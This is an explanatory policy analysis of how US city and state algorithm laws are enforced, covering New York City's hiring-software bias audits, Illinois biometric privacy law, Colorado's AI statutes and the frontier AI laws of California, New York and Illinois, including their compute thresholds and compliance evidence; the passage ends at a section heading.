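# What city and state algorithm laws reveal about enforcing AI rules

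## The laws and the steps of enforcement

Most American rules for software that identifies, ranks or judges people come from cities and states, because Congress has passed no general law on artificial intelligence (AI). Illinois restricted the collection of fingerprints and face scans in 2008. New York City has enforced an audit requirement for hiring software since July 2023. Colorado passed a broad AI statute in 2024 and replaced it two years later. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law for the companies that build the most capable models, known as frontier models. Enforcing these laws means finding out whom they cover, checking for compliance, bringing cases against violators and collecting penalties.

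### Eight laws

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 covers employers and employment agencies that use an automated employment decision tool (AEDT), meaning software that substantially assists or replaces human discretion in hiring or promotion. They must get a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor, who calculates selection or scoring rates by sex, race and ethnicity. They must also post a summary of the audit online and tell candidates about the tool.

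The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 (BIPA) requires a private company to get a person's written consent before it collects a fingerprint, face scan or similar identifier. If the company does not, the person can sue, which is called a private right of action. The person can recover statutory damages, a sum per violation set by law, without proving financial loss.

Colorado's SB 24-205 was the first comprehensive state AI statute, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It required developers of "high-risk" AI and deployers, the businesses that use such systems on customers or job applicants, to manage the risk of discrimination. The law was due to take effect on June 30, 2026 (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026), but the legislature replaced it that May. Its successor, the Colorado General Assembly's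 *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to consequential decisions, such as those about jobs, loans, housing or health care. A business must give notice that it uses automated decision-making technology and explain an adverse result within 30 days. It must also let people correct wrong data and, "to the extent commercially reasonable", offer human review.

California's legislature made the first serious attempt at a frontier AI law with SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. According to *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025), critics objected to the bill's new liability for AI harms, its requirement that developers be able to shut down their models, and its customer-identification rules for cloud companies.

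A year later Newsom signed a narrower bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is a company that has trained or begun training such a model and had, with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue the year before. It must publish and follow a frontier AI framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risk. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. Developers must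 also publish a report with each new model and tell the state about four kinds of event that the statute lists as critical safety incidents.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act started out tougher but ended up close to California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* repeats most of SB 53's definitions word for word and adds compulsory registration. Illinois followed on July 6, 2026 with SB 315, now the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Its main difference from the other two laws, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), is that a large developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance.

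| Law | Whom it covers | Main duties | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 (New York City) | Employers and employment agencies using AEDTs | Yearly bias audit, public summary, notice to candidates | City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection | $500 for a first violation, $1,500 for later ones; each day of unlawful use counts separately | In force |
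| BIPA (Illinois) | Private companies collecting biometric data, with exemptions | Written notice and consent, public retention policy | The people affected, through lawsuits | $1,000 if negligent, $5,000 if intentional or reckless, or actual damages if higher | In force |
| SB 24-205 (Colorado) | Developers and deployers of high-risk AI | Reasonable care against discrimination, impact assessments, notices | Attorney general | $20,000 per violation, under the state's Consumer Protection Act | Never took effect; legislature replaced it in May 2026 |
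| SB 26-189 (Colorado) | Developers and deployers of technology that materially influences consequential decisions | Documentation, notice, explanation, data correction, human review | Attorney general | As for SB 24-205 | Start date January 1, 2027, subject to a court challenge |
| SB 1047 (California) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training cost | Safety protocol before training, shutdown capability, yearly outside audit | Attorney general | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | Governor vetoed it in September 2024 |
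| SB 53 (California) | Frontier developers, with most duties on large ones | Framework, model reports, incident reports within 15 days | Attorney general | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | As SB 53 | As SB 53, with 72-hour incident reports and registration | Attorney general; an office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Start date January 1, 2027 |
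| SB 315 (Illinois) | As SB 53 | As RAISE, plus a yearly independent audit | Attorney general; state emergency management agency | $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for failing to register | Start date January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties from 2028 |

The three enacted frontier laws reach beyond their states' borders. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as a de facto national standard, because developers will offer the same models in those states and everywhere else.

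### From coverage to penalty

All eight laws depend on the same sequence of steps. Somebody decides that the law applies, and the covered party performs its duty or fails to. If it fails, somebody has to notice, prove the violation and obtain a penalty. Meanwhile, the law has to survive governors, legislatures and courts. A weakness at any of these points can leave a strict law without effect.

The regulated business is usually the first to judge whether it is covered. A New York employer knows how much weight its recruiters give a software score, but outsiders mostly do not, which is one reason counts of compliance with Local Law 144 are hard to interpret. Computing-power thresholds are similarly hard for outsiders to check, because the developer holds the records of its own training runs. SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to recommend updated definitions every year and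 to consider whether outsiders could verify who falls under them. New York and Illinois require large developers to register, and Illinois must publish a list of those registered.

A frontier developer may redact parts of a published document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. A company can therefore comply fully and still give the public an incomplete account.

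How a violation is discovered depends on who can see it. A worker knows that the time clock took her fingerprint, but a job applicant may never learn that software ranked him. For frontier models, most signs of trouble are inside the company, so the three statutes rely on incident reports, confidential summaries of risks from internal use and, in California and Illinois, whistleblower protections. All three exempt incident reports from public-records requests, so journalists and researchers will see only what officials release, mostly anonymized yearly totals.

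Violations are easy to prove under some laws and very hard under others. Under BIPA, a plaintiff does not have to show that losing her fingerprint data harmed her. An attorney general who accuses a frontier developer of making a misleading statement about catastrophic risk must contend with an exception for statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. In Colorado, the attorney general must generally give a business 60 days to fix a violation he considers fixable, and can skip this step only by showing that the business acted knowingly or repeatedly. This requirement expires in 2030.

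The amounts companies can owe vary in ways that do not track the danger. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a company just above the law's revenue line. California State Assembly staff listed a cut from an earlier maximum of $10 million among the amendments that narrowed the bill. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, SB 1047 would have set penalties at up to 10 percent of the cost of computing for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the maximum would have been $10 million and then $30 million. BIPA's amounts are much smaller individually, but they add up. An Illinois employer that negligently takes the fingerprints of 1,000 workers without consent can owe $1 million, as much as California can demand from a frontier developer for one violation.

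Two of the eight laws, SB 1047 and SB 24-205, never came into force. Congress or the federal courts could still override those that did. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. States have also limited what their own cities can regulate. SB 53 overrides local rules on catastrophic risk from frontier developers adopted in 2025 or later, and Illinois reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state, so neither Los Angeles nor Chicago could pass an equivalent of Local Law 144 for frontier models.

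### Who does the enforcing

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144. It takes complaints, can investigate on its own initiative and can bring violations before an administrative tribunal without first going to an ordinary court. It also polices many other businesses and workplaces, so its staff must divide their attention between hiring software and other work.

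An attorney general is a state's chief legal officer, with the power to demand documents and to sue on the public's behalf. Large companies take the office seriously, but it must choose its cases from the whole of state law, and its capacity depends on the legislature. For the budget year that includes the first six months of SB 26-189, the Colorado General Assembly gave the state's Department of Law an extra $46,190, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time post. The law covers employers, lenders, landlords, schools and insurers across the state, although some insurers and health providers are largely exempt. New York and Illinois charge large developers a share of the cost of administering their frontier laws. In New York, the new office in the Department of Financial Services runs the reporting system and enforces some provisions, while the attorney general enforces others, according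 to the law firm Davis Polk.

Private plaintiffs need no public budget. A lawyer who expects a share of the damages can gather thousands of small claims into one class action, and companies cannot count on a busy official overlooking them. But such lawyers go where the damages are, which may not be where the harm is worst. BIPA is the only one of the eight laws built on private suits. By their express terms, SB 26-189, the RAISE Act and SB 315 create no new private right of action. California's SB 53 reserves its civil penalties to the attorney general, but it lets an employee responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents sue over retaliation for a protected report. Once she shows that the report contributed to her treatment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way regardless.

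### Disclosure duties and conduct duties

A disclosure duty requires a company to publish, notify or report. A conduct duty requires it to take some other action, such as obtaining consent or repairing a flaw, or to refrain from one, such as releasing a model. Anyone with a browser can check whether a company has posted a required document, but that may be weak evidence that people are safer or better treated. Whether the company took reasonable care is closer to what the public wants to know, but an enforcer usually needs internal records and expert witnesses to establish it.

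Local Law 144 is mostly a disclosure law. It sets no minimum result for the bias audit, so an employer whose audit shows a wide gap between groups can publish the figures and keep using the tool, though other discrimination laws still apply. BIPA forbids companies from collecting biometric data until the person agrees. Colorado moved from regulating conduct toward requiring disclosure when it dropped the duty of care and the impact assessments. Human review is the main conduct rule it kept. New York State made a similar move. The bill its legislature passed in 2025 barred the release of models posing an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", as quoted by the Future of Privacy Forum, but the final text contains no such ban.

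The frontier laws combine the two types in an unusual way. As Singer and Phillips-Robins point out, SB 53 lets the company choose the standards and methods in its framework but then requires the company to follow what it has written, which turns a voluntary promise into an enforceable conduct duty. The obvious weakness is that a vague promise is hard to break, and a developer can lawfully revise a precise one if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. In favor of this approach, the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, defends mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics of SB 1047 had made the related argument that a fixed threshold of computing power could come to cover routine models while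 missing smaller, more efficient ones with worrying abilities.

### How far the evidence reaches

These laws are useful evidence because they show how employers, vendors, lawyers and officials respond to actual incentives. BIPA has been law for 18 years, and New York City has been enforcing Local Law 144 for more than three. The laws also differ on choices that a designer of AI rules has to make, such as who may sue, how large the penalty is and whether the duty concerns paperwork or behavior. Their failures are informative too, if it is clear at which step they occurred.

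The enforcement record is an uncertain guide to how the frontier laws will work. Most of it concerns ordinary commercial software, whose harms are common, affect identifiable people and can still be remedied by a court. The frontier laws aim at rare events on the scale of a mass-casualty attack. A fine after such an event is a poor substitute for preventing it, and the best evidence may be on the developer's own servers. A method that works against fingerprint time clocks could therefore fail under the frontier laws, even if they are well drafted.

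The frontier laws are also new. California's SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, and the state's first yearly summary of reported incidents is not due until 2027. New York's first summary is due in 2028. In Illinois, the audit duty begins in 2028, and the state's first incident report is due by January 1, 2029.

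## Who decides that a law applies

New York City employers decide whether Local Law 144 covers their hiring software, and they do not have to tell anyone what they decided. An employer that posts nothing may consider itself outside the law, or it may be breaking it. The frontier laws similarly leave AI developers to determine whether a model took more than 10²⁶ operations to train.

### From the statute to the final rule

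Laurie Cumbo, then a member of the City Council, sponsored the hiring bill in early 2020, and the city enacted it in late 2021. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, a 2024 paper on how to audit such software, quotes the statute's definition of an automated employment decision tool (AEDT). The first part of the definition covers any software built on machine learning, statistics or similar methods that produces a simplified output, such as a score or recommendation. Most software that ranks job applicants would fit. But the software counts as an AEDT only if the employer also uses its output to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making", and the definition does not say how much assistance is substantial.

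The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had to decide when software substantially assists or replaces human discretion. It held two rounds of public comment and twice postponed the law's start before issuing a final rule in April 2023, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), the most detailed study of how employers responded. Under the rule, software meets that standard only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on human judgment or other evidence.

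Suppose a company picks its hires by combining a software score, an interview and a rating of past experience. The company needs an audit if the score counts for 40 percent and the other two for 30 percent each, but not if all three count equally, even though the software still helps determine who gets the job. The law applies to every stage at which an employer advances or rejects candidates, so a score that alone decides who gets an interview should be covered. But few recruiters write down numerical weights, and without them, whether a company needs an audit depends on how it describes its own process.

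Two employers can therefore use identical software but have different legal duties, and someone who applies to both may be protected by an audit at only one. This matters more because, as far as Wright and colleagues could tell, no vendor sold a tool that entirely replaced human judgment, so nearly every case depends on the meaning of "substantially".

The law also places duties only on employers and employment agencies. Most employers lease their tools from vendors, many of them based outside the city, where it cannot regulate them. The law does not require vendors to tell the city which employers are their customers. There is also no formal procedure for contesting an employer's conclusion that it is exempt.

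### A search of 391 employers

Wright and colleagues, a team from Cornell University and the research institute Data & Society, studied what a job seeker could find. They began with 568 employers that had recently hired Cornell graduates, then added leading internship providers and the employers they had identified in a pilot search for audits that summer. Dropping businesses far from New York left 511 employers, and the team selected 391 of them at random.

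The search ran from October 24 to November 9, 2023, less than four months after enforcement began. The team trained 155 students for an hour and assigned each four employers, with some overlap. For each employer, a student spent up to 30 minutes on the company's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages, recording anything that might be an audit or a notice to candidates. The researchers checked these finds and removed false positives. Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests products, then emailed the employers twice to ask whether the team had missed anything.

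Of the 391 employers, the team found 18 that had posted audits and 13 that had posted notices. The 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time accounted for 14 of the audits and 12 of the notices. Only 11 employers had posted both documents in a form that complied with the law as the researchers read it.

Students found the search frustrating. They clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit, and often ran out of time. Some employers had put the documents in a page footer, others in a careers FAQ or behind a drop-down menu, among privacy notices, diversity statements and pay audits. Of the documents that students took for bias audits, fewer than a third were.

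Most audits were PDF files of tables, and none explained enough to help an applicant who found one decide whether to apply. The law does not even require audits to explain that a lower ratio means a wider gap between groups. It also does not require figures on how the employer's human reviewers treat the same groups, so an applicant cannot tell whether avoiding the software would help.

The published results looked very good. Because several employers had posted their vendor's report, there were only 13 distinct audits, which contained 386 impact ratios. An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. Under a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination, and only nine of the 386 were that low. The auditors had left out a fifth of the ratios, as the city's rules allow when a group makes up less than 2 percent of the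 data. Most of the omitted ratios were for Indigenous people.

Wright and colleagues suspect that employers with bad results kept them private, though the tools may really have been that even-handed. In a companion study, people who work in the audit industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post the audit. One employer had taken down an audit with low ratios for two groups before the students started, and it did not answer the team's questions. This evidence is consistent with selective publication but does not prove it.

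Employers had a reason not to post an audit, since it can become evidence in a discrimination case. The researchers calculate that the city's fines come to at most $547,500 a year, and argue that a federal or private suit could cost far more. The settlement they cite, over software that rejected older applicants, was for $365,000, which is less than that maximum. But the maximum assumes a $1,500 fine every day for a year, and the researchers knew of no complaints to the city.

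### What the missing audits mean

According to Wright and colleagues, finding 18 audits among 391 employers does not show that the other 95 percent broke the law, because an outsider cannot tell whether a missing document is a violation or means that the law does not apply. They call this situation null compliance. The term describes what the public knows, since each employer is in fact either complying or not.

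The study lists seven possible reasons for a missing document. The employer may not use an AEDT, or may have decided that its software falls outside the definition. It may never have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor, since the trade was new at the time. It may have an audit and be hiding it. It may have emailed its notice to applicants, which the law permits, and the students would not have seen it because they did not apply for jobs. Or it may have posted everything somewhere the students did not look. Only some of these reasons involve breaking the law.

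The difficulty is a missing denominator. The 18 employers are 4.6 percent of the sample, but the compliance rate is the share of *covered* employers that posted an audit. If every employer that posted one was covered, then:

compliance rate = 4.6% ÷ share of employers using a covered tool

| Share of employers using a covered tool | Number out of 391 | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 391 | 4.6% |
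| 50% | about 196 | 9% |
| 25% | about 98 | 18% |
| 10% | about 39 | 46% |
| 4.6% | 18 | 100% |

The search cannot show which row is right. Surveys indicate that AI is common in recruitment, but they count software that schedules interviews or summarizes résumés, which may have no part in choosing candidates. Of the 26 employers that replied to Consumer Reports, 23 said the law did not apply to them. If those answers were typical and correct, about 12 percent of employers would be covered and compliance would be about 40 percent. But these were the few employers willing to reply, and their judgments about whether the law covered them may be wrong.

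The count of 18 may include companies that had no duty to post, since one employer published its audit with a long disclaimer saying that its tool was not an AEDT. The team also drew its sample from a pool that included employers from its pilot search, where it had already found 14 employer audits. This probably made the posting rate higher than it would be among New York employers generally. Because the list came largely from a university careers office, it overrepresents professional jobs and may not reflect warehouses or shops well.

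The study has stronger evidence about applicants. Trained students who had half an hour per company mostly could not find the documents, and an ordinary applicant is unlikely to do better. The study also found a hint that the law changed behavior in a way that counting audits would miss. One company said it used covered tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs. Whether this helps its New York applicants depends on how fair its recruiters are.

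More recent work has the same limitation. In January 2025, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino published *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, which describes lessons from audits they had collected under the law while building software to help employers comply. No matter how many posted audits are collected, they contain no information about employers that posted none. The state comptroller's later review covered how the city looks for violations.

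### A threshold measured in computing power

SB 53 applies to a system based on how much computing went into it, rather than how people use it. A developer can estimate that amount before training starts, and it doesn't depend on how a customer describes its hiring process. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer, according to *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the California Department of Technology's page on its duties under the law. Reinforcement learning is training in which a model attempts tasks and the developer rewards good results. A company therefore cannot stay below the threshold by dividing the work into stages. The rule does not list computing spent on experiments or on running another model to produce training data, so a developer could do more of either without raising the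 official count.

When the law passed, the law firm Orrick's guide *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warned that cheaper computing and heavy investment could push more models over the threshold and bring more developers under the law. But by late 2026 some of the leading models were below the threshold. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, disclosed on December 4 that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. These included some that had advanced the frontier. He added in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that many had used considerably less.

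The statute's counting rule does not seem to bring these models back under the law. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other work after the initial training. Outsiders cannot check whether Anthropic counts exactly as the statute does.

SB 53 still covers Anthropic if the company has trained, or started to train, even one model above the threshold. Kaplan's statement allows for this because he wrote "most" rather than "all". In a reply to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have exceeded the threshold without contradicting the statement, though this is an outsider's guess. Anthropic has in any case acted as though the law applies to it. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect,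 the company published a framework for complying with it.

Some duties, however, depend on the model rather than the company. The law requires a report at release only for a new or substantially modified frontier model, according to the National Law Review's summary. LegiScan's *Bill Text*, a copy of the enacted statute, shows that the confidential summaries of risks from internal use also concern frontier models. Anthropic could therefore release a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and owe no report on it, even if it was the most capable model on the market.

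If a new model appears without a report, the public cannot tell whether the developer broke the law or used too little computing for it to apply. This is the same null compliance problem as in New York City, but on a smaller scale. Only a few companies could plausibly build such models, so the attorney general could ask each of them how much computing it used. Questioning thousands of employers in New York City would take a large staff.

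The revenue threshold has a different problem, which is that it depends on the previous year's sales. An Assembly committee first set it at $100 million to spare smaller startups, according to California State Assembly staff, and later amendments raised it to $500 million. Revenue is easier to verify than computing, at least for companies that publish accounts. But a new laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and few customers could train a model using far more than 10²⁶ operations and not count as a large frontier developer. It would still have to produce a report on the model, but not a frontier AI framework.

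California cannot adjust either number quickly. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general change by regulation which developers it covered. According to California State Assembly staff, amendments replaced that power with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology. The first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027 (California Agency Reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*), less than a month after Kaplan's article. Any change would then need a new statute. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, count the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

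### Other ways to draw the line

The simplest fix would be to lower the threshold. On November 30, 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed cutoff of 10²⁵ operations. He argued that it would burden smaller developers and so favor the richest laboratories, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. He also said the cutoff was about 100 times too low to match leading models, which he estimated use roughly 10²⁷ operations. Kaplan's disclosure four days later suggests that this estimate is at least ten times too high for most of the year's Claude models. The concern about small companies is more serious, but a law can exempt companies below a set revenue from the heaviest duties. A lower threshold would also become outdated if training methods keep improving.

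A legislature could measure ability more directly. Kaplan's article focuses on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text after its first stage of training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed that laboratories use it, with other measurements, to set voluntary limits on their progress. Loss helps forecast how strong a model will be after that stage, but Kaplan cautions that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It doesn't measure what models gain from reinforcement learning, which teaches them to write code and solve scientific problems. A law that used loss to decide which models it covers would therefore miss some of the abilities that worry legislators most, and officials would depend on the developer's own measurements.

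If a law covered companies instead of models, the exact count for each model would matter less. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, published by the research group Epoch AI, that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A company on that scale is plainly at the frontier, however efficiently it trains each model. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative filed with the state's attorney general, lists several measures of a company's scale, including a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI, more than $500 million a year in AI research spending and more than 500 AI staff. It pairs them with a separate requirement about the capability of the company's systems.

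Tests like these would cover a well-funded laboratory with no revenue. They could also cover a large company whose AI is unremarkable, which is presumably why the initiative has the capability requirement. A law that covers companies must still specify which of their models need a report. Requiring one for every release would produce many reports on minor models, while limiting the duty to a company's most capable model would leave the company to judge which one that is. California may be moving toward broader coverage. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced next steps that include baseline standards for all AI developers. If the legislature adopted them, the threshold would determine only who has extra duties.

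For hiring software, Wright and colleagues recommend basing coverage on the tool's purpose. Any system that turns job seekers' data into a score or ranking would need an audit, regardless of how much weight the employer says it gives the result. Employers would have much less room to exempt themselves, and two employers with the same software would have the same duty. It would also remove a possible benefit of the current rule, which gives employers a reason to rely less on software.

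The researchers also want employers to send their audits to a common repository in a standard format, so that applicants would know where to find them and researchers could follow the ratios from year to year. But a company that wrongly considers itself exempt would not file, so it would not appear in the repository or in the registers of large developers that New York and Illinois require. Illinois's fine of $1,000 a day for failing to register helps only if someone notices that a developer is missing from the register.

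The city could address this by requiring every employer hiring there to post either an audit or a signed statement that it uses no covered tool, and why. A missing document would then be a violation, and officials would know how many employers the law covers. The students found a few employers that had already posted such statements voluntarily. Some said only that they did not rely *solely* on automated tools, which is not enough to escape the law, and this mistake would have stayed hidden if they had posted nothing. The requirement would create paperwork for every shop and restaurant that has never used hiring software, though the city could exempt small employers.

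Frontier developers could declare with each release whether training the model took more than 10²⁶ operations and how they counted them, which would be only a slight burden. The public could not verify the declaration, and California would still need access to training records to do so, but the attorney general would have a specific statement to test. The state's yearly review of the definitions must aim for ones that are simple to apply and that let developers know before training begins whether they will be covered. The computing threshold does well on both.

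## What New York City's bias audits measure

The calculations in a Local Law 144 bias audit are simple enough to do in a spreadsheet. How much the result reveals about an employer depends mainly on whose records the audit uses, and the city gives employers, vendors and auditors a lot of freedom to choose them.

### From applicant records to a ratio

The auditor starts with historical data, which are records of how the tool treated real applicants or candidates for promotion. Each record must include the person's sex, race or ethnicity, and result. If there are too few records for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines test data only as audit data that are not historical. The department has set no standard for test data or statistical significance, according to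 its guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023).

If the tool selects people for the next round or sorts them into classes, the auditor calculates a selection rate for each group, which is the number selected divided by the number who applied. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest rate to get the impact ratio. In a sample audit printed in the rule, a résumé screener selects 667 of 1,390 men (48 percent) and 555 of 1,181 women (47 percent), so the women's ratio is 0.98.

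The auditor then repeats the calculation for seven racial and ethnic categories and for 14 combinations of race and sex. The combinations can reveal gaps that don't appear in the broader groups. In the sample audit, the lowest ratio for any racial group is 0.84, but Native American women have a ratio of 0.79 compared with white men. The tool selected seven of only 17 Native American women. If it had selected one more, their ratio would have been 0.90. Because these women make up less than 2 percent of the data, the auditor could omit their ratio, but would have to explain why and still report their number and selection rate.

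Other tools give each person a score. For these, the auditor calculates a scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median for the whole sample, and compares the groups' rates in the same way. But few employers interview exactly the top half of their applicants. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median. The scoring rates are equal, so the impact ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers and 16 of them are men, a woman's chance of an interview is a quarter of a man's, but the audit does not show this difference.

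The employer's posted summary gives the date, the source of the data, and each group's size, rate and ratio. It also states how many people the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown, and when the employer began using the tool. The employer has to keep the summary online until six months after it last uses the tool.

### A ratio without a passing score

The impact ratio and the 0.8 threshold, known as the four-fifths rule, both come from federal employment guidelines. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, which means that a practice disadvantages a group whether or not the employer intended it. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces workplace civil rights law, has called the test "merely a rule of thumb". An employer can still lose a discrimination case with a ratio above 0.8, or win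 one with a ratio below 0.8 by justifying its practice.

New York City adopted the ratio but not the threshold. The rule's second sample audit covers an imaginary tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". In that audit, Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33.

An employer whose audit shows a low ratio could still lose a case under other laws. Since December 19, 2025, New York State's Human Rights Law has expressly allowed people to prove discrimination by a practice's effect alone, according to the law firm Jackson Lewis. JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* explains that an employer whose AI tool has a discriminatory effect must then show that the tool is related to the job and necessary for the business, and that no less discriminatory practice would serve. Federal policy is moving the other way. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving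 Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), former EEOC chair Charlotte Burrows describes the Trump administration as attacking this kind of liability. The legal consequences of a low ratio in New York therefore depend increasingly on state and city discrimination law.

### When employers pool their data

An audit can combine records from several employers that use the same tool. In the invented example below, employer A's use of the tool disadvantages women and employer B's disadvantages men.

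| | Men selected | Women selected | Lowest impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 50 of 100 (50%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 0.60, for women |
| Employer B | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 150 of 1,000 (15%) | 0.67, for men |
| Pooled | 150 of 1,100 (13.6%) | 180 of 1,100 (16.4%) | 0.83, for men |

Both employers have impact ratios well below 0.80, but the pooled ratio is above it because the gaps run in opposite directions and partly cancel out. Employer B has ten times as many applicants as employer A, so its results count for more in the pooled audit. A woman applying to employer A, where men do better, would therefore read an audit in which women appear to do better.

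Pooling employers' data can hide a gap even when both employers disadvantage the same group. Suppose one employer selects 50 percent of its 400 male applicants and 35 percent of its 600 female applicants, and another selects 10 percent of 600 men and 7 percent of 400 women. The ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.70 at each employer but 0.92 in the pooled data, because women were more likely than men to apply to the less selective employer. If women had been more likely than men to apply to the more selective one, pooling would have exaggerated the gap.

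The city's rule permits both pooled audits. An employer may rely on one if it gave the auditor its own historical data or has never used the tool. The employer's data need not make up any minimum share of the pool, and under the city's guidance, the companies need not be hiring for the same type of position. Even an employer with three years of its own data, enough for a significant audit, may post pooled results if it contributes those data. The rule's résumé-screening example uses records that a vendor collected from several employers.

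Pooling data across customers helps because a small company may not have enough applicants for a meaningful calculation. But the pooled result measures the tool's average effect across customers, while an applicant wants to know about one employer and one job. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports on a Stanford study of how hiring tools can pass bias audits while still discriminating by race and role.

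### Inside the audit trade

*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), the companion study to *Null Compliance*, draws on interviews with 17 people who had experience of the law. The team sent 42 invitations and held the interviews by video between July 2023 and January 2024, roughly the first six months of enforcement. Most interviewees carried out audits, prepared companies for them or certified them. Their employers included data science companies, consultancies and law firms. Two researchers coded each interview by theme. Some auditors with published audits declined to take part. Because the sample is small, the study can show what problems arise but not how often.

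Auditors often had trouble getting data. The vendor often holds the records, has no duties under the law and may worry about exposing its product. Some interviewees said that nondisclosure agreements between vendors and their customers blocked access to data they needed. One said they had to be aggressive with a vendor to get enough data for a proper audit. Clients could also be reluctant, and some handed over full data only after the first results pointed to a problem.

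The auditor who had to press the vendor also said the city's guidance barely covered how to choose a sample, so someone acting in bad faith could easily pick records that gave excellent results. The guidance indeed has no specific requirement about which historical data to use, and says only that the audit should explain any limit to a region or time period.

The city forbids auditors from using guesses about applicants' race or sex, but interviewees said the practice continued, with guesses often based on names. One client had no data on gender and assumed an even split because the national population is about half female. If the client then assigned each applicant a sex without regard to the results, the two groups would have had similar selection rates no matter how biased the tool was. Other clients collected no data on sex or ethnicity and concluded that their tools could not be biased.

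Auditors also disagreed about whether to advise their clients. Some thought an auditor should only assess a system, while others helped clients fix the problems they found and argued that close cooperation produced better data and a better audit. Many audited companies they already had a relationship with. Groves and colleagues also heard that some employers had another department do the audit, although the city's rule disqualifies anyone who works for the employer. Because there was no recognized standard for auditing algorithms, one firm borrowed from general assurance standards and from draft criteria written by another organization in the study.

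Auditors had several complaints about the statistics. In nine of the interviews, they described the four-fifths rule as a flawed target that their clients still needed them to address. The city had switched the scoring calculation from the average to the median partway through, which caused delays and extra work. One auditor objected that the audits compare each group with whichever has the highest rate, whereas traditional analyses choose the groups before looking at the data. With 14 combinations of race and sex, some of them tiny, the top rate is often partly due to luck, which makes every other group look worse.

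One auditor said in an interview that the audit process had given clients a single document describing their AI system and made them think about using it responsibly. This benefit is internal to the company, and applicants may never notice it.

### The 116 published audits

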